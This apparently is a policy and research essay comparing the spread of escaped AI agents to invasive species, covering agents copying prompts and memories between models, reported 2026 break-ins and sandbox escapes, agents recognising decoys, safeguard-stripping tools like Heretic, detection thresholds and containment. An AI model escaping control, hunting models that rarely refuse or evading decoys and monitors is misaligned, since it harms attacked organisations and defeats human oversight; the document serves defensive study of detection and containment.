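The weights of the larger Qwen model take up about 119 gigabytes. The text that makes one agent different from another, such as instructions, notes and records of past work, might take up 100 kilobytes. Over a 100-megabit connection, the weights would take more than two and a half hours to copy and the text about a hundredth of a second.

Some people therefore think an agent would spread as prompts and memories. It would copy these text files to a new computer or account and connect them to whichever model was available there, which would read them and continue the same project. If one company closed the account, the agent could move its files to another company's model or to an open-weight one. It wouldn't need a powerful processor or access to anyone's weights.

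In this kind of copying, the new agent would inherit its goals, contacts and passwords from the text, but its abilities and refusals from the model. The same files might therefore produce a working agent on one model and be refused by another. Selection would favour text that many models will act on, or text that directs the agent towards models that rarely refuse. Copies would also inherit whatever an agent had added to its notes, which makes the inheritance Lamarckian.

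This strategy still depends on someone running the model, and a company that hosts it can see the agent's requests and cut it off. In early 2026 the hosts' control seemed a strong defence, because open-weight models were poor at long tasks and an agent would have had to rely on one of a few closed providers. That defence is weaker now that open-weight models handle most of the agent traffic on OpenRouter, although most of that traffic still passes through hosts that could intervene. It is also unclear how often an altered set of notes would work as well as the original. If most changes made an agent worse at surviving, its descendants would die out.

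Researchers have partly demonstrated that AI agents could multiply without being adopted. Air and colleagues report that in 2024 Cohen and colleagues built a prompt that spread from one AI application to another. In a four-machine demonstration, each copy passed on the original prompt along with the model's weights.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to passing on a memory. The one that started the message board sent its research notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. The new agent called it "my predecessor" and continued the work. On 19 July, after most of the original agents had stopped, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that the earlier ones had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. But OpenAI, not the earlier agents, had started the later ones.

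### Which steps people have observed

For a population to sustain itself without being adopted, agents would have to complete every step in this table repeatedly.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Break into outside systems | Observed several times in 2026, when tests reached real organisations |
| Break out of a confined environment | Observed in the OpenAI tests |
| Recruit agents that are already running | Observed, with about 1,200 agents on one message board |
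| Pass useful knowledge to later agents | Observed, including between different models |
| Take over a machine and start a working copy | Demonstrated only on undefended machines that researchers had set up |
| Have the copy make further copies | Demonstrated only in the same experiments, for three steps |
| Keep finding or paying for enough hardware | No known case |
| Survive attempts by developers and hosts to shut them down | No known case |
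| Add agents faster than they disappear, without people starting new ones | No known case |

The last three steps determine κ and μ in the real world, so nobody can yet put reliable numbers into Crawley and Tanaka's model. The absence of known cases is some evidence that lasting escape is still difficult, since a population that grew quickly would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence against the existence of a small population that grew slowly and avoided attention.

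## How much warning there would be, and how to detect spread early

How long people would have to act against a small, quiet population of agents depends on three things: the smallest population they can notice, the size at which it becomes dangerous, and how fast it grows. If people can notice V agents, the danger starts at H agents, and the population doubles every d days, then

warning time = d × log₂(H/V)

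If V is 10,000 agents and H is a million, a population that doubles every month gives about 200 days of warning, while one that doubles every day gives less than a week. Noticing the population at 1,000 agents would add about 100 days in the slow case but only about three in the fast one.

The formula assumes steady growth. Some plants instead stay scarce for decades and then spread quickly. Ecologists call the wait a lag phase.

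### Lags in plant records

*Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024) looked for lags in the dates on herbarium specimens, the pressed plants that botanists keep. The study covered 3,505 naturalised species in nine regions, including Australia, Japan, the UK and the United States. Many species had naturalised in several regions, so the study had 5,711 time series. In 35% of these, a slow phase came before a faster one. These lags averaged 40 years, and the longest was 320 years, for the sycamore maple, which botanists first recorded in Britain in 1613.

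The other 65% had no detectable lag, so lags are less common than ecologists had assumed. The true share of species with a lag could be somewhat higher, because species still in a lag today aren't counted. Annual plants that fertilise themselves were less likely to have a lag, presumably because a plant can produce the next generation alone within a year. Other traits explained little. Of 1,292 species that had naturalised in more than one region, 12% lagged everywhere, 30% nowhere, and 58% in some regions but not others.

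The lags may have ended when seeds reached a climate that suited the plants better. Among species with enough specimens to compare, 98% occupied a different climate after the lag on at least one of two measures, usually a colder one. People may have first introduced them to places that barely suited them. Any spreading plant will meet new climates, so Robeck and colleagues ran the same test on plants without lags, splitting each record into an earlier and a later part, and found smaller shifts. They still can't rule out that there were too few early specimens to show where a plant was growing.

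### Shorter lags where somebody was looking

*Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* (Daehler, 2009) draws on better records. From 1919 the botanist Harold Lyon directed the planting of hundreds of foreign species in a valley near Honolulu to find out which could reforest damaged land. For three decades he and his grounds manager reported every year which ones were escaping. Twenty-three species planted there later became invasive pests. The woody ones took 14 years on average to produce their first wild seedlings, and the two herbs took five. Although the records cover 89 years, no species took longer than 22 years.

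Schmidt and Drake put the same delay at about 80 years for ornamental plants in Hawaii, based on the dates when botanists first collected each species. Some of the difference is probably real, because Lyon planted beside half-wild vegetation, whereas an ornamental may spend decades in a town garden with nowhere nearby to spread. But Lyon was also searching for escaped plants, unlike most collectors, so those escapes were probably noticed sooner.

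Even Lyon's lags may overstate how long the plants took to spread. Daehler writes that every species began to spread within a few years of maturity, but the paper's data include a guava that fruits after three or four years, and nobody recorded it escaping until the eighteenth year. Sixteen of the 23 escapes were first recorded between 1937 and 1943, although those species were planted as early as 1920 and as late as 1935. Perhaps people searched harder between 1937 and 1943.

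Poor records can make a species appear to spread after a lag when it hasn't spread. If a herbarium takes in 100 foreign plants a year for 40 years and 1,000 a year afterwards, a species that makes up a steady 1% of them will go from one specimen a year to ten without having spread. Robeck and colleagues corrected for this by including each year's total of foreign specimens in their model.

Ordinary exponential growth also looks like a lag to anyone who notices it late. A population that starts at ten and doubles every five years reaches 320 after 25 years and 10,240 after 50. *Population growth lags in introduced species* (Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2021) tried to separate this slow start from a real delay in 36 introduced populations of deer, sheep and other hoofed mammals. Seventeen grew significantly more slowly than their biology would allow, and nothing the researchers measured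 explained how long the delay lasted. However, 28 of the 33 source studies contained only two counts, which isn't enough to distinguish a long delay followed by rapid growth from slow growth throughout.

AI incidents can be misread in the same way. Anthropic found its January break-in only in August, after going back through its records. A chart of such incidents by date of disclosure would show a sudden rise in the summer of 2026, partly because people had started looking.

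### Why populations wait, and what agents might wait for

A small population can struggle to grow because scattered individuals fail to find mates. According to *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle on an oceanic island*, the gypsy moth took about 20 years to spread 500 metres from where it first arrived in the United States. Agents that depend on collaborators could be held back in the same way while their numbers are below Crawley and Tanaka's critical population.

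Other populations lack some condition they need to spread. Kelly and colleagues mention the heath banksia, an invader in South Africa that didn't spread for more than 40 years, until a series of fires. Australians call plants that have naturalised but not yet spread "sleeper weeds". In *Next-Generation Invaders*, Duursma, Gallagher and colleagues (2013) modelled where 292 of them could grow as the climate changes. They projected that the area suitable for many of these species at once would shrink by 8.8% across the continent by 2035, but grow by more than 45% in the Australian Alps and Tasmania's temperate forests by 2065.

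Stored weights could wait for cheaper hardware. Say an agent needs a processor that costs $1,500 a month and can earn its owner $400. Nobody runs it. If the price of hardware halves every year, running it becomes profitable after just under two years, though nobody has touched the file. (All three figures are invented.)

Something similar seems to have happened with safeguard-stripped models. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted the GitHub projects that use them. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began around when Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, matured, and before the supply of stripped models jumped. The timing suggests that the models were already good enough for many developers, who had lacked an easy way to run them.

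Adaptation is the remaining cause. A plant may need a lucky mutation or a cross with a related species before it can spread, but people can change a model deliberately and much faster. In November 2025, a free tool called Heretic made it possible to remove a model's safeguards with a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new models with their safeguards removed. Not counting compressed copies, people produced about 89 such models a month before the tool and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

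### Why plant years do not convert into software months

One could try to convert biological lags into lags for AI agents by counting generations. A tree in Lyon's valley might take four years to set seed, so a lag of 14 years is about three and a half generations. In Air and colleagues' demonstration, a model copied itself three times in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about once every 54 minutes. At that speed, three and a half generations would take about three hours.

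That figure is useless if the agents are waiting for hardware prices to fall, which takes two years however fast they copy themselves. Similarly, the banksia's generation time didn't determine when the fires came. Agents may also have to wait for a new product, a change in the law or a company's next budget, all of which happen at human speed.

There is no standard plant lag to convert. *The impacts of biological invasions*, a 2025 review, cites lags of 3 to 140 years among 197 plants. *Microbiome transfer from native to invasive species may increase invasion risk* (2024) points out that harmless newcomers and future invaders look the same because nobody can predict lags. Similarly, a stripped model with 50 downloads a month could remain harmless or later spread widely.

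### What nine clean surveys show

If people search for an invader and find nothing, either it isn't there or they missed it. Suppose each survey has a 30% chance of finding an invader that is present, and that surveys succeed or fail independently. The chance that n surveys all miss it is 0.7ⁿ, which gives

0.7⁸ ≈ 5.8% and 0.7⁹ ≈ 4.0%

The chance that every survey would miss it falls below 5% after nine surveys. If each survey had only a 10% chance of finding it, that would take 29 surveys.

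Field biologists routinely deal with this. *Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes* describes surveys that look for snakes under covers laid out as shelter. With about 95 covers per site, surveyors found snakes on 33% of visits to sites where they were present, and the paper recommends seven visits for 95% confidence. (The formula above gives eight.) With the ten covers used in a national scheme, the detection rate fell to 19% and the number of visits needed rose to 15. Because the detection rate was itself an estimate, the number needed could have been anywhere from 7 to 30.

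The 4% is the chance of nine clean surveys if the invader is present. It isn't the chance that the invader is present, which also depends on how likely that was beforehand, as Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, explain. If A is the probability of absence before anyone searched, the probability of absence after nine clean surveys is

A / (A + (1 − A) × 0.04)

Someone who initially put the chance of absence at 50% can now be 96% sure that the invader is absent. If they had good reason to expect the invader and put that chance at 10%, they can be only 73% sure.

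For AI agents, the weak point is the assumption that surveys are independent. If there is a 20% chance that the whole population runs on private computers that the surveys never reach, and a 4% chance that nine surveys would all miss a population they can reach, the chance that all nine miss it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04, or about 23%. Ninety surveys would still leave it at 20%, and only a different kind of survey could lower it further. Speed matters too, since nine monthly surveys span eight months, and a population that doubles every month grows 256-fold in that time (though it should also become easier to find).

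### Six ways to watch for spreading agents

An early detection system would therefore combine signals with different blind spots.

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses | Who holds the data | Cost to privacy | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of variants and downloads | Supply of stripped models, and rough popularity | Unlabelled variants, copies passed on privately, and all use after download | Model hubs, mostly in public | Low | Researchers count from time to time |
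| Routing data | Which models handle agents' requests | Requests sent straight to developers, and models run locally | OpenRouter, Vercel | Low for totals, high if anyone reads the requests | Companies publish totals |
| Decoy systems | Attacking agents, including those on local models | Agents that attack nobody or recognise the decoy | Security companies, researchers | Low | Decoys in use, but identifying the model is experimental |
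| Agent identifiers | Which agent acted, and for whom | Agents without one, including most local agents that want to hide | Cloud companies, websites, identity services | High if they link one person's activity across sites | Partial and mostly voluntary |
| Hosting and payment records | Who rents hardware, and how fast their use grows | Home computers and stolen accounts | Cloud companies, banks | High | Billing records exist, but not for this purpose |
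| Incident reports | Failures that somebody noticed and had to report or chose to | Unnoticed incidents, and most of those involving local models | Developers, victims, regulators | Moderate, since reports can include victims' data | Some legal duties, many gaps |

Hub counts are the easiest to start with. Laufer and colleagues note that Hugging Face makes each model's creation date, tags and download count public, and *The ATOM Report* builds its trends from daily snapshots of the totals. But researchers designed the existing counts for other purposes. *The ATOM Report*'s count of derivatives leaves out files that uploaders have repackaged for home computers. That makes sense for measuring how much developers build on each model, but those files would be the most important ones for early warning. 10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies of stripped models, more than two for every original.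 A monitor would also have to track modifications of modifications, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* traced 7% of downloads to models at least two steps from the original.

Anyone tracking the number of stripped models should also use the same counting method each time. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal uses, found 11,598 on Hugging Face, while Sokhansanj counted 8,608 the following month. Someone who switched from the first method to the second would have reported a drop of about a quarter. Relying on Hugging Face's own labels would be worse, because the site had flagged only 16.5% of the models in the larger count.

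Decoys can reveal agents running on local models because they record what an agent does to the outside world. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built fake services that hand over fake credentials only after the visitor does something revealing. One part of the decoy makes the agent write a short record of a change to the system. Models word such records differently, so a program can compare the text with samples from known models. Other parts delay a response to measure how long the agent's software will wait. In laboratory tests, the decoys identified the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time, and the right agent software from four in 92% of runs. Agents told to lie about their model still gave useful clues in their writing. A fine-tune that the program has never seen is harder to identify, because the program matches the writing to the closest model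 it knows.

If one machine in 1,000 is a decoy, a group of agents that attacks 1,000 machines at random has a 63% chance of hitting at least one decoy. But Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking agent that recognised 97% of openly available decoys when its prompt listed the signs to look for, compared with 19% without the list. If the group avoided 97% of decoys, its chance of hitting one would fall to 3%, so defenders would have to keep changing the decoys.

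Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, but the public didn't learn whose agent it was until OpenAI came forward five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Agent identifiers, which are digital credentials that show which agent is acting and on whose behalf, could shorten that delay. Google Cloud ties each agent's identity to the environment it runs in, so that another agent can't reuse stolen credentials, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. On the open web, agents can identify themselves with markers such as Web Bot Auth, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends even where websites don't enforce them. *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers the whole chain from a person to an agent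 to the agents it delegates to.

Identifiers reduce the number of agents that need checking, even though agents trying to hide won't identify themselves. If ten of every 1,000 agents visiting a website are dangerous and 90% of the harmless ones carry valid identifiers, 109 agents remain unidentified. The dangerous ones make up about 9% of that group, compared with 1% of all visiting agents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from a research centre on AI governance, recommends that lawmakers require more reliable attribution of agents.

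Of these signals, only hosting records would show an agent renting more and more hardware. In a 2023 paper for GovAI, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government make providers of computing power verify who their customers are, much as banks must. They had highly capable models in mind. Extending these checks to everyone who rents a single processor would intrude on the privacy of many harmless people, and an agent using a hijacked account would appear under the victim's name. Providers would intrude less if they watched for unusual growth and asked for a customer's name only when they saw it.

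### Incident reporting in 2026

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states define an incident in essentially the same way, and no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

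OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack, but the EU's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future attacks may not be, while Fischer and Presta think the duty is unclear. In November, Australia announced plans for rapid mandatory reporting (Telecompaper, *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*).

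Voluntary reports have been slow. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Anthropic did better in one respect. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how the company itself told the US government that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. But the model had filed them between May and August, and Anthropic did not disclose the episode publicly until October. The White House then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and its task force put an official in charge of designing a process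 for this.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades companies on safety, found the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

Most of these schemes depend on a large developer knowing what its model did. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers of open-weight models often can't know this, and call for reporting duties that cover the whole supply chain. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that local models could power a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, no developer would have a log of it, so the first report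 would have to come from a victim or a host.

Reports would also arrive earlier if they included near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its definition of an incident, and GovAI recommends reporting them. If one break-in attempt in 50 causes serious harm, a regulator who hears only about serious harm will miss 49 attempts on average before the first report. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about near misses, so GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for those that report early and candidly.

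### When to start an investigation

There are no agreed thresholds for detecting spread, so the ones below are starting proposals. Whoever runs the system should adjust them after learning how often each is crossed in an ordinary month. Most alarms will be false, as they are when screening for any rare invader, so crossing a threshold should lead to questions, not a ban.

| Signal | Proposed trigger |
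|---|---|
| All stripped models on a hub | New originals in a month exceed twice the average of the previous six months |
| One stripped variant | More than 10,000 downloads in total, and monthly downloads have doubled two months in a row |
| Routing data | Stripped variants reach 1% of agents' tokens |
| Decoys | The same combination of model and agent software attacks decoys at three unrelated organisations within a week |
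| Identifiers | The share of agent traffic without a valid identifier doubles in a month |
| Hosting records | Agents on one account rent more machines or open more accounts for a week without any person's approval |
| Incident reports | One confirmed case of an agent starting a working copy outside its operator's control |

The trigger for a single variant needs both conditions. About 8% of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had more than 10,000 downloads, so the download condition alone would have flagged more than 900 of them.

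The hub trigger would have gone off in November 2025, Heretic's first month. If the 132 models made with the tool were 55.5% of that month's originals, there were about 238 originals in all, compared with an earlier average of 89. An investigator could have found the cause by reading the models' descriptions. But the trigger would have missed the growth in projects that use stripped models, which began before the jump in supply, so a hub count should be paired with a count of applications.

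Even one case of an AI agent copying itself outside its operator's control should count as a warning, because nobody has yet reported one outside an experiment. Reports of ordinary cyberattacks, such as the hundreds Japan's privacy regulator received in October, are too common and have too many different causes to be used this way.

The threshold for starting an investigation must also be lower if the investigation will take longer. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in 23 days after an alert about similar activity. A population that doubles every two days would grow about 2,900-fold in that time. To finish before such a population reached 10,000, a 23-day investigation would have to begin when there were three agents, while a three-day investigation could begin at about 3,500.

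## When spread can be reversed, and what containment would involve

Finding a spreading population early helps only if someone can stop it. Biologists distinguish eradication, which removes every individual from a defined area, from containment, which keeps a population within limits without removing all of it. Eradication is usually expensive, but it ends, whereas containment has to continue as long as the population survives.

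### How often eradication succeeds

*Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) covers 173 campaigns against invasive plants, invertebrates and plant diseases that began between 1914 and 2009. In 88 of them (50.9%), the authorities declared the species gone. The true success rate could be higher, because the paper counts ongoing campaigns as failures.

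Campaigns that began within about four years of the species' arrival or detection were likely to succeed, and later ones were unlikely to. Campaigns against infestations smaller than 4,905 hectares (about 49 square kilometres) succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 32.5% for larger ones. For the smaller infestations, the rate rose to nearly 90% where authorities also banned people from moving plants or equipment that might carry the pest. For the larger ones, starting within eleven months of noticing the problem raised the success rate from 15.2% to 46.6%.

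Speed looked less important in an earlier analysis by the same group. In *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012), Pluess, Cannon and colleagues tested whether four factors affected the success of 136 campaigns: reaction time, the extent of the infestation, knowledge of the species, and whether the campaign took place on an island. Only extent had a statistically significant effect. But most authorities had reacted within a year, so there were few slow campaigns to compare.

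The later study's methods could use incomplete records and search through many possible cut-offs, so they could find patterns that the earlier analysis missed, but also patterns that don't hold elsewhere. When the researchers tested the model behind the 4,905-hectare figure on campaigns that hadn't been used to build it, it classified only about two thirds of them correctly. The link between size and failure may also exist partly because failing campaigns let pests spread, since the researchers recorded an infestation's largest area if it grew during a campaign. The four-year and 4,905-hectare cut-offs are therefore rough guides at best.

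The best-known figures on infested area come from Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn's 2002 study of 53 infestations of 18 weed species in California. *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (2007), a summary from EPPO, a European plant protection body, reports that eradication almost always worked below one hectare, about 30% of the time between 1 and 100 hectares, and about 25% of the time between 100 and 1,000. Above 1,000 hectares, it was very unlikely. *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* (Marchioro and Faccoli, 2021) gives a lower figure for small infestations, citing the same study for a success rate of only about 50% between 0.1 and 1 hectare.

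Even small infestations can be hard to eradicate. Valliere, Parra and Algiers (2026), in *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes*, revisited 279 infestations that staff had treated in a national park beside Los Angeles. The infestations averaged about half a hectare, yet staff had eradicated only 23% of them, probably in part because weeds kept spreading back in from the city and the rest of the park. But about 86% of all the infestations had shrunk, so treatment usually controlled the weeds even where it didn't eradicate them.

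Eradication campaigns have the highest success rates against rats, goats and other vertebrates on islands. In October 2011 the main database listed 784 successes and 88 failures. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz et al., 2022) covers 1,550 attempts on 998 islands and reports a success rate of 88%. Plants are harder to eradicate because their seeds can survive in the soil for years after the last visible plant has gone. Of 30 plant eradication projects in the Galápagos, four succeeded.

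### The mussels in Darwin

In August 1998, a survey of Darwin Harbour, in northern Australia, found no introduced marine pests. Another survey in March 1999, after the wet season, found extensive populations of the black-striped mussel in Cullen Bay Marina (Wells 2019, *Environmental Emergency*). The timing was lucky, because a national programme was making its first survey of the port, according to Charles Darwin University's *Introduced Marine Species*. Biologists soon found the mussel in other marinas too.

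The Northern Territory government declared a natural disaster, then closed and quarantined three marinas. Between 3 and 22 April, workers poured about 163 tonnes of liquid bleach and more than four tonnes of copper sulphate into Cullen Bay's marina and lock. The campaign cost the government more than A$2.2 million and was the first anywhere to eradicate an established marine pest, according to the Northern Territory Government's *Aquatic pest eradications*.

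This was possible partly because the marina covered only 12.5 hectares and the mussels had probably arrived less than six months earlier. A lock separated the water from the open harbour, so workers could poison the marina without the tide washing the chemicals away. The government also had the power to keep private boats where they were. Bleach and copper kill most other marine life as well, which people might accept in a marina but not on a coral reef.

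The mussels may also have been confined to the marina before anyone noticed them. The species prefers brackish water, and Wells suggests that the sudden change to much saltier water killed larvae as they left through the lock. NIMPIS's *Mytilopsis sallei*, an entry in Australia's marine pest database, lists later arrivals on foreign fishing boats in 2000, 2005 and 2006, and in the seawater systems of yachts as late as 2010. None is known to have established a population, but the port has had to keep checking boats.

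### Four AI cases

According to EPPO's summary, people should attempt eradication only if they can answer yes to a list of questions, including whether they can prevent new arrivals, whether they have effective methods for every situation, and whether their money will last until the end. Together with the results on size and the mussel campaign, these questions suggest four conditions for success: limited spread, detectable targets, no reinvasion, and someone with the authority to act. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of AI spread.

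| | Small extent? | Detectable? | Safe from reinvasion? | Authority to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's servers | Yes, a limited set of data centres | Yes, from the developer's own records | Yes, unless someone steals the weights | Yes, the developer |
| Open-weight model on commercial hosts | Often, if few companies offer it | Yes, by each host | No, since anyone with the weights can start again | Partly, since each host controls only its own machines |
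| Downloaded weights on private machines | Unknown | Hardly, if the model runs offline | No, since any copy can produce more | Only the owner, or police who know where to look |
| Agents on hijacked machines | Perhaps, at first | Sometimes, when they attack or use a lot of computing power | Not until owners fix the flaw that let them in | Divided among many owners and countries |

A closed model meets all four conditions, but its developer still has to search thoroughly. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI missed a version of its research models in its first shutdown.

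Hosts of an open-weight model can remove the copies they run, which may account for most of its use, but customers can then switch to another host or download the model. Some customers will take much longer to switch, a problem the House committee chairs warned about with Chinese models inside American products.

Downloaded weights are the worst case because eradication requires finding every copy. If there were 10,000 private copies and investigators had a 99.9% chance of finding and deleting each one, they would probably miss about ten. Their chance of deleting them all would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. With only ten copies, it would be 99%. This is a good reason to act while a stolen or dangerous model is still in very few hands.

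Agents on hijacked machines could be easier to eradicate than stored weights files in one respect, since a single remaining copy of a file is enough to make more. Pluess and colleagues point out that people needn't remove every individual of a species with a strong Allee effect, because the population dies out once it falls below a critical size. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the same is true of agents that depend on one another to spread, and removing agents faster raises the critical size steeply.

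### What happened to Conficker

Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows machines through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before. Later versions also spread through weak passwords and USB sticks. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions from the worm's creators. Security companies and internet registries formed a working group, which registered or blocked the addresses before the creators could use them. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than a hundred national and other domains. The group blocked most of those too, and the creators eventually abandoned the worm.

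Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the group had cut the worm off. They compared 62 countries and saw no visible effect from the national centres meant to help people clean their computers. The infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Some internet providers may have decided that a disabled worm didn't justify contacting customers. But infected machines often had other weaknesses, and some carried a second, more dangerous infection.

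Conficker was therefore contained but not eradicated. Containment worked because the infected machines needed instructions from outside. An AI agent that uses a hosted model also depends on an outside service, and the host can stop it by closing its account. An agent that carries its own weights, like the worm that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated, could keep working without contacting anyone.

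Such an agent would be easier to notice than Conficker, though, because a capable language model needs gigabytes of memory and a powerful processor, while Conficker put little strain on the computers it infected. The owner of a small office server would probably notice if a model took it over, but the operator of a large data centre might not.

### Containing what nobody can remove

Patching, or fixing the flaws that agents exploit, can stop growth even if many machines remain vulnerable. In Crawley and Tanaka's rule for independent agents, a population shrinks if κq, the average number of agents that each one adds, is less than μ, the share that disappears. Suppose a quarter of attempts succeed, each success adds one agent, and a fifth of the agents disappear in each interval. If owners fix a fifth of the vulnerable machines, the success rate falls to

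0.25 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.20

and growth stops. If four in five attempts succeeded at first, owners would have to fix three quarters of the machines. This assumes that agents choose targets at random. Agents that could recognise unpatched machines from a distance would lose much less.

Revoking credentials is faster when agents depend on stolen passwords or API keys. Revoking one key can disable every agent that uses it, including those nobody has found. But defenders have to know which keys the agents copied. In the Hugging Face attack, later agents regained administrator access with material that earlier ones had left in a shared store. To prevent this, *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) recommends tracking every file that a misaligned agent created or opened and blocking other agents' access to it.

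Hosting companies can close accounts, limit how many machines an account can rent without human approval, and check who their largest customers are. These limits would affect the largest models most, because few people can run them at home. They would hardly affect most stripped variants, which are small enough to run on a home computer. That gap may be acceptable if the largest models are also the most dangerous, but small models have been getting more capable.

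Staged release keeps a model's spread reversible for longer. A developer first offers the model through its own servers, perhaps to a few vetted users, and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examines what the developers of widely downloaded models report about staged release and four other techniques. One of these is tampering evaluations, which test what a model does after someone has tried to remove its safeguards. A staged release needs such tests because a trial on the developer's servers shows only how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, and some people will remove those safeguards as soon as they can download the model.

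### Whether hosting would simply move

Model hubs look like a promising place for limits because a few accounts supply most of the stripped models that people download. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that 1,303 Hugging Face accounts hosted such models in September 2025, but 20 of them accounted for 85.8% of the tracked downloads, and five accounted for 60.6%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which would be 65 accounts, so it must mean the top five.) In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs found similar concentration among the people who compress models for home computers. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of these, mradermacher, made 36% by itself.

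Suppose that Hugging Face closed all 20 accounts and that a share m of the lost downloads moved elsewhere. Total downloads would fall by

0.858 × (1 − m)

The total would fall by 60% if 30% of the downloads moved, but by less than 9% if 90% moved. Nobody has measured what share would move.

A lot of movement is likely. Triangle104, the account with the second-largest number of compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of its models still circulate. The program Ollama has its own public library of models. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, offers stripped ones for as little as $0.20 per million input tokens. It also commissioned a stripped model from a well-known developer, and other people uploaded 73 compressed copies of that model to Hugging Face.

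Even if a hub deleted every stripped model, people could still download what they need to make new ones. WYSU points out that both the tools and the models are available on Hugging Face and GitHub, and Heretic can strip an ordinary open-weight model with one command. An ecologist would consider each ordinary model a source of reinvasion. To remove those sources, the hub would have to stop offering the ordinary models too.

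However, many people use whatever is easiest to install. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found using stripped models, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of stripped models, powered 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's library included it by default. A developer who chose Dolphin for convenience may not search an obscure file-sharing site for a replacement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly predicts that many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, but raises concerns about highly motivated people who do.

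Limits at hubs would therefore probably reduce casual misuse much more than determined misuse. Researchers could use the removal of Triangle104 to estimate m. They could check whether downloads of other copies of the same models rose after the account disappeared, and compare those downloads with downloads of similar models' copies from accounts that stayed.

### Weak removal and harder targets

Removing only the easiest targets leaves a population that is harder to remove. Suppose 1,000 copies of a dangerous model are online, 950 visible and 50 well hidden. Each round of removal finds 90% of the visible copies and 10% of the hidden ones.

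| Round | Copies before removal | Share that are hidden | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 5% | 86% |
| Second | 140 | 32% | 64% |
| Third | 50 | 81% | 25% |

By the third round, the same method removes a quarter of the copies instead of most of them. Chassang compares this to antibiotic resistance, in which doses too weak to stop ordinary bacteria favour resistant ones. An agent that repeatedly meets weak safeguards without being contained can also learn to get around them, then pass on what it has learned in files, prompts or code. Chassang concludes that laboratories with poor security harm everyone else by teaching agents to evade control.

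The table also shows the weakness of this argument. The remaining copies are harder to find, but there are only 50 of them. A model that investigators can't find is also hard for new users to find, so selection for hidden copies may also be selection for slow growth. The argument is more persuasive for agents that can learn, or for people who can redesign what they release, as Conficker's developers did when they switched to 50,000 addresses a day.

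Doctors usually respond by treating aggressively and with more than one method. Similarly, a model hub, the main hosts and the owners of vulnerable systems could act on the same day, so that copies that escape one method don't have time to spread before the next. Chassang also suggests that developers hold back some of their most capable models for monitoring and intervention, as doctors do with some antibiotics, so that other agents couldn't practise against them. But the public would then go without the benefits of those models, and people outside the companies would find it harder to check what the models could do.

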